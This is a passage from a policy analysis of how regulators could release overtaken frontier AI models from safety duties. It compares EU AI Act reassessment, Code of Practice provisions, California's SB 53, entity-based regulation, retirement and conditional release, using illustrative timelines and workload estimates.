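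Changing California's threshold would also have a more direct effect than changing Europe's, because the state defines a frontier model by compute alone. If the Legislature raised the figure to 10^27, every model below it would immediately stop being a frontier model, including any that were still dangerous. Until the figure changes, no model loses that status. The revenue test is more flexible because it is based on the previous calendar year. A developer whose revenue falls below $500 million can stop being a large frontier developer without needing approval.

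In a report that Newsom had commissioned, Bommasani and colleagues recommended that lawmakers provide ways to replace a measure as well as update its value. SB 53 allows for this, because the department can recommend a definition that does not use compute.

### One model under each design

Suppose the Commission designates a model on 1 January 2027 and the model falls behind 18 months later, on 1 July 2028. Suppose also that the Commission judges models only by rank, so it will release this one at its first review after that date. The table shows when the duties would end.

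| Rule | Duties end | Time after the model fell behind |
|---|---|---|
| 12-month sunset, first renewal missed | 1 January 2028 | 6 months too early |
| Request on 1 July 2028, decided in three months | 1 October 2028 | 3 months |
| 12-month sunset, renewed once | 1 January 2029 | 6 months |
| Request on 1 July 2028, decided as slowly as Marketplace | 19 August 2029 | 13 to 14 months |
| Measured exit after a year behind, with four months' notice | 1 November 2029 | 16 months |
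| Three-year review | 1 January 2030 | 18 months |

The AI Act's request rule can be the fastest of these rules or one of the slower ones, depending on the Commission. The provider also has to time its request carefully, because if it asks too early and the Commission confirms the designation, it must wait another six months before asking again. If it never asks, the duties continue indefinitely.

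Under the two rules with fixed dates, the delay depends on when in the cycle the model falls behind. It averages half the interval, which is six months for yearly renewal and 18 months for a three-year review. The delays in this example happen to match those averages.

A three-year review period looks too long for most closed models. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5.1 less than 17 months after releasing it, and GPT-4o after 32 months. Both would be off the market before the Commission reviewed them. A three-year review would mainly matter for open-weight models, which stay in use, and for the few closed models that companies sell for more than three years.

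If the Commission judged models by absolute capability, the dates would be different. A dangerous model would keep its status at every renewal and review. An exit based on measurement would have to use another condition, such as an equally capable model having been available to download for a year.

### The reviewing load

If 165 models exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, as forecast, reviewing each one every year would require 165 decisions a year, or about three a week. A three-year cycle would require 55 a year, or about one a week. If every provider could request reassessment, did so as often as the AI Act allows and received an answer in three months, each model would be reviewed every nine months, for a total of 220 decisions a year.

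The number of people this would take depends on what a review involves. Assume that checking documents and existing test results takes one person 20 working days, that retesting the model with current tools takes one person 100, and that each person works 220 days a year.

| Rule | Decisions a year | Staff for a document check | Staff for new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month sunset | 165 | 15 | 75 |
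| Three-year review | 55 | 5 | 25 |
| Requests every nine months | 220 | 20 | 100 |

These durations are illustrative, but the difference between the last two columns is important. No regulator is likely to assign most of a team the size of the UK's AI Security Institute to retesting old models every year, so yearly renewal would probably become a check of documents the providers wrote.

The actual workload would be lower. Companies will have withdrawn some of the 165 models by then, and several product versions may count as one model. Under the present AI Act, only providers of designated models can request reassessment, and most of the 165 would have the status because of their compute rather than by designation. A measured exit would also need fewer decisions, because the Commission would act only on models that had met the condition.

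A sunset clause saves work only if the regulator lets models lose their status without examining them. If it missed one renewal in ten, 16 or 17 models a year would lose their status unexamined. If one in twenty of those were still dangerous, a dangerous model would lose its status by mistake in most years. Missing one in ten of the three-year reviews would instead leave five or six providers a year with duties that their models might no longer warrant, until the regulator caught up.

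## Lighter duties for older models instead of full release

Renewals, reviews and expiry dates all either keep every Article 55 duty in place or end them all. A regulator could instead keep an overtaken model's systemic-risk status but reduce its provider's duties. The provider would then still be reporting incidents and protecting the model's parameters if the model later proved dangerous. This would save the provider less than full release, so it makes sense only if the dropped duties are expensive and prevent little harm.

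### Which duties lose value with age

Of the duties on an older model, repeating the full evaluation loses the most value, because the same tests should give about the same scores if nobody has changed the model. Yet under the EU's *Code of Practice*, evaluation teams should have at least 20 business days for most risks and test methods, and the provider normally has to bring in outside evaluators too.

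A new evaluation is worthwhile when something around the model has changed. The Code requires evaluators to be at least as good as likely attackers at getting the most out of a model, and attackers get better at this as tools improve. A provider could therefore run cheap automated tests on an old model and repeat the full evaluation only if those tests, or a new attack technique, gave it reason to. The Code already provides for such "lighter-touch" tests between full evaluations.

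The duty to assess and mitigate risk includes some work that becomes less useful as a model ages and some that remains useful. Writing new risk scenarios for an old model mostly repeats earlier work, but filters that block dangerous requests protect people only while they are running. Filtering should cost less over time, since a company can often reuse filters it built for newer models, but it stays useful until attackers can download an equally capable model.

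Incident reporting remains useful for older models and takes little work. Providers that follow the Code must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, a serious security breach within five days, a death within 10 and other serious harm within 15. They have nothing to report if a model causes no incidents, and they can watch for incidents across all their models at once. An incident with an old model can also reveal a fault in a newer one. Under the Code, a serious incident involving a similar model is a reason to reconsider whether a model's risks are acceptable.

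The value of protecting a model from theft depends on what a thief could download instead, not on the model's age. GPT-5.1 scores below the downloadable Kimi K2.6 on Epoch AI's index, so OpenAI could argue that the Code already waives this protection for GPT-5.1. However, the Code doesn't specify how to compare capabilities, and a model with a lower general score could still be dangerously strong in biology. Dropping the protection for one old model would also save little if it runs on the same servers as the company's newest model.

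### What the Code of Practice already allows

Providers that follow the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. The Code requires them to update the report "at least every six months" if the model is "amongst their respective most capable models available on the market". It sets no fixed schedule for updating reports on their other models.

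The word "respective" limits the comparison to the provider's own models. OpenAI can end the regular updates for an old model by releasing better models of its own, while a small developer has to continue them for its best model, even if that model is two years behind the frontier. If the old and new releases come from the same pre-training run, they may count as versions of a single model, and the updates would continue for both.

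Like older models, leading models can be exempt from regular updates, so the difference between the two is smaller than it looks. A provider can skip a leading model's six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, or if the provider will release a more capable model within a month.

Larger savings come from the provision on models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

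| Task | Most capable models | Other models | "Similarly safe or safer" models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-monthly report updates | Yes, if the model has changed | No | No |
| Updates when the case for accepting the risks weakens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation by independent experts | Yes, if the provider can find them | Yes, if the provider can find them | No |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Yes | Yes | No |
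| Public summary of the report | If needed to manage risk | If needed to manage risk | No |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*The EU Code of Practice*, a FAR.AI talk, gives the example of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. If a company shows that the most capable model is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little left to do specifically for those two. The same reasoning applies to an old model and its successor. It also gives the provider a reason to install the successor's better filters on the old model, because a model with weaker safeguards would not qualify for lighter duties.

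The provider must know the reference model well. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models and for any model on which it has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the parameters. A provider that downloads a competitor's open-weight model gets the parameters but probably not the rest, so in practice the comparison is almost always between models from the same company. Among these provisions, only the waiver for theft protection compares a model with the whole market.

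The rules on reference models have a weak point. A model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment under the Code, as long as the provider has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A provider could therefore use a poorly tested model from 2024 to avoid testing a later one, although only if the later model was no more capable in any way that mattered. If a reference model no longer qualifies, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it had skipped.

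The Code's provisions are voluntary and may be temporary. Under Article 55, as reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers can rely on the Code until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. Providers that follow neither the Code nor a standard must show that they comply by other adequate means. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter recommended reviewing it regularly, for instance every two years. A review could further lighten the duties for older models without amending the AI Act, because the Act already allows proportionate safety work.

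### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that lawmakers regulate large developers and pay less attention to individual models. Its sample law, published by the Carnegie Endowment, would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The company would stay regulated regardless of which of its models fell behind.

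The law could require a company to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying. Between disclosures, the company would report any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability. This would avoid a difficulty with rules based on rank, which require someone to decide whether an update has created a new model.

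Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI services are more like financial products than medicines. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does later, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. The comparison with banking fits a closed model such as GPT-5.1, whose safety continues to depend on OpenAI's filters and security. An open-weight model is more like a drug, except that its users can change it.

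They also give a reason to keep monitoring older models. Suppose a company's best model can work on its own for long periods but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, while a much weaker model from the same company has it. Someone who used both models could be more dangerous than someone who used only one. A regulator that looked only at the weaker model's scores would miss this.

The approach covers small developers poorly. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons, and write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate such models. If only a few companies made them, a second set of rules for those companies might work. Otherwise, they see a case for strengthening critical infrastructure. They warn that limits on possessing or using models would threaten personal liberty and might not work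 without international cooperation.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reprints a law that combines the two approaches. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework covering all their frontier models and review it at least once a year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A company must publish a new report on a model only when it releases that model or a substantially modified version of it.

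California already requires less work from developers for an older model than for a new one, and the remaining duties do not end when a competitor releases a model. A developer also cannot excuse an old model by pointing to another AI model that gives the same answers, because the law excludes information from its definition of catastrophic risk only if people can find it publicly in a source other than a general AI model.

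SB 53 still depends partly on the model, however, because it only encourages companies to report incidents with models below the compute threshold. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is right, that model is below the threshold, and OpenAI would not have to report an incident with it in California, even if other models made the company a frontier developer. The Legislature found that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation. California is not the only state with this kind of law. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group ARI, counts three states that have enacted statutes on frontier safety frameworks.

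### Small hosts and new owners

Company-level duties fail if the developer transfers the model to another company. Suppose a large developer sells an old model to a firm with 20 employees, which keeps it running for business customers. The buyer spends far less than $1 billion on research, so the sample law does not cover it. The buyer is not a frontier developer under the wording of SB 53 either, because it never trained the model.

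Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that when a company splits itself up to stay below a threshold, courts and regulators already know how to treat the parts as one company. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies to prevent this kind of avoidance. These methods work against a shell company, but not against a real sale to an independent buyer.

Systemic-risk status has the advantage of belonging to the model, so it would remain after a sale, but it is less clear who would have the duties. A buyer of a finished model does not fit the AI Act's definition of a provider well, because it neither developed the model nor had it developed. The buyer could become the provider by modifying the model, but under the European Commission's one-third rule, modifying a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have to take more than 10^25 FLOP, far more than a small buyer is likely to use. The seller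 might legally remain the provider without being able to see how anyone uses the model.

Hosting raises a similar problem, even when no model is sold. If a developer uploads its model to a public repository, the Commission treats the developer, not the repository, as the provider. A small company that runs a copy for customers may be the first to notice a serious incident, but running the copy does not by itself give it the provider's duties. Under the Code, providers should make it easy for others to report incidents to them, but this helps only if others choose to report.

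Lawmakers could require notice before a sale and make the buyer accept the remaining duties in writing. Britain has taken a step in this direction with a new end-of-life principle in its code of practice. The principle, described in the UK Government's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, covers both transferring a model to a new owner and decommissioning it.

### Retirement as an exit

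A provider can also end most of its work on these duties by withdrawing the model. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 in December 2026, after selling it for 16 months. That is about as long as it plans to sell GPT-5.1 and half as long as GPT-4o. If OpenAI had asked to be released from its duties for GPT-5.1 on the day the model launched, and the Commission had taken as long as it did over Facebook Marketplace, the decision would have come only about three months before the model's planned shutdown in April 2027.

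For a closed model with a fixed shutdown date, a regulator could excuse the provider from one more full evaluation without deciding whether the model should lose its systemic-risk status. The provider would keep its filters, incident reporting and security in place until the shutdown. If it postponed the shutdown, the evaluation would be required.

Withdrawal does not end everything at once. Under the Code:

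- monitoring of the model's use ends when the provider takes it off the market
- protection against theft continues until the provider securely deletes the parameters or publishes them, unless the waiver applies
- records of serious incidents must stay on file for at least five years
- technical documentation must stay on file for at least 10 years after the model's release

The rules are less clear about an incident that comes to light after a model is withdrawn. The Code's reporting deadlines run from the day the provider learns of its model's involvement, and no provision expressly ends them at retirement. The Commission also counts a model's use as part of its lifecycle, alongside its development and time on the market. So if a provider withdraws a model in April and in June links it to a death in March, it should probably still report the death.

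A closed model can also stay in use after its provider withdraws it. The Commission lists copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as one way of placing it on the market, and such a copy may keep running after the provider stops selling access. A company might also keep using a withdrawn model inside its other products.

Withdrawing an open-weight model achieves little, because other people will still have copies and can share them after the developer deletes its download page. The developer's duty to protect the parameters ended when it published them, and its monitoring duty may end when it deletes the page, even though the model remains as easy to get as before. A regulator could reasonably refuse to treat an open-weight model as retired while copies circulate widely, at least for incident reporting.

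### What a conditional release would need

A regulator could go further and release an old model from its duties but reimpose them if circumstances change. Similarly, the European Commission's guidelines require a provider that has successfully contested a classification to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. But neither the guidelines nor the AI Act contains such a procedure for a model that newer ones have overtaken.

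Before release, the provider would evaluate the model one last time with current tools, a large token budget and outside experts. The results would be the baseline for judging later changes. The provider would also state what would make its conclusions wrong. The Code already requires a similar statement in every model report, so this should add little work.

The release decision would then name the events that restore the duties. A reasonable list might be:

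- a planned change that could make the model much more capable, such as new tools, further training or a larger computing budget
- evidence that someone else has achieved such a gain
- a serious incident involving the model or a similar one
- a surge in use, for instance twice as many users as at the final evaluation
- the removal or failure of an important safeguard
- a sale of the model to another company

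Under a conditional release, the provider would have to report events that should restore its duties, so it would still need to look for them. If release ended all incident tracking, the provider might never learn of such an incident. Conditional release therefore has to leave some monitoring in place, which makes it much closer to lighter duties than to full release.

Another difficulty, identified by Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that a developer has a reason not to look for a dangerous property if finding it brings the developer under regulation. A provider with a conditional release would have the same incentive. The regulator can reduce the problem by choosing events that are hard to overlook, such as adding a tool or doubling the number of users, and by accepting reports from outside researchers. It could also require the same short set of tests every six months, so that the provider could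 not avoid a bad result by not testing.

Some duties should return faster than others. The provider can complete a new evaluation before a planned change, as the Code already requires when a deliberate change weakens the case for accepting a model's risks. After an unexpected event, the provider should resume filtering and incident reporting at once and have a short deadline for the evaluation. The six months the Code allows after a reference model loses its standing would be too long if people were already using the old model for attacks.

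### An old model with new tools

Suppose a company obtains a conditional release for an old closed model in June 2027. In its final evaluation, the model solved 30% of a set of difficult hacking exercises, and the company's framework calls for stronger safeguards at 50%. In October the company plans to add a tool that lets the model run its own code and correct its mistakes. With the tool, the model would solve 55%.

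The result depends on the rule, and on whether the company or an outsider supplies the tool.

| Rule | The company adds the tool | An outsider publishes the same tool |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | No duty to test | No duty to test |
| The Code as it stands | Full assessment before launch | Assessment within a reasonable time after the company finds out |
| Conditional release that names new tools | Duties return before launch | Duties return if the company is still monitoring |
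| SB 53, if the model is above the threshold | New report if the company counts this as a substantial modification | No new report on the model |

Under the Code, the company would discover the 55% before launch and have to strengthen its safeguards or hold back the tool. A conditional release would work as well if it named new tools as an event. If it named only "a large capability gain", the company could launch the tool without measuring anything and say it knew of no gain.

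A tool published by an outsider is harder to deal with. Suppose it comes out on 1 October, the company notices on 1 November, and a 20-business-day evaluation ends on 26 November. Attackers would have had eight weeks to use the older model with the tool before anyone confirmed the danger. If the company had kept its filters running instead of switching them off in June, they could have blocked some of the attackers' requests during those weeks.
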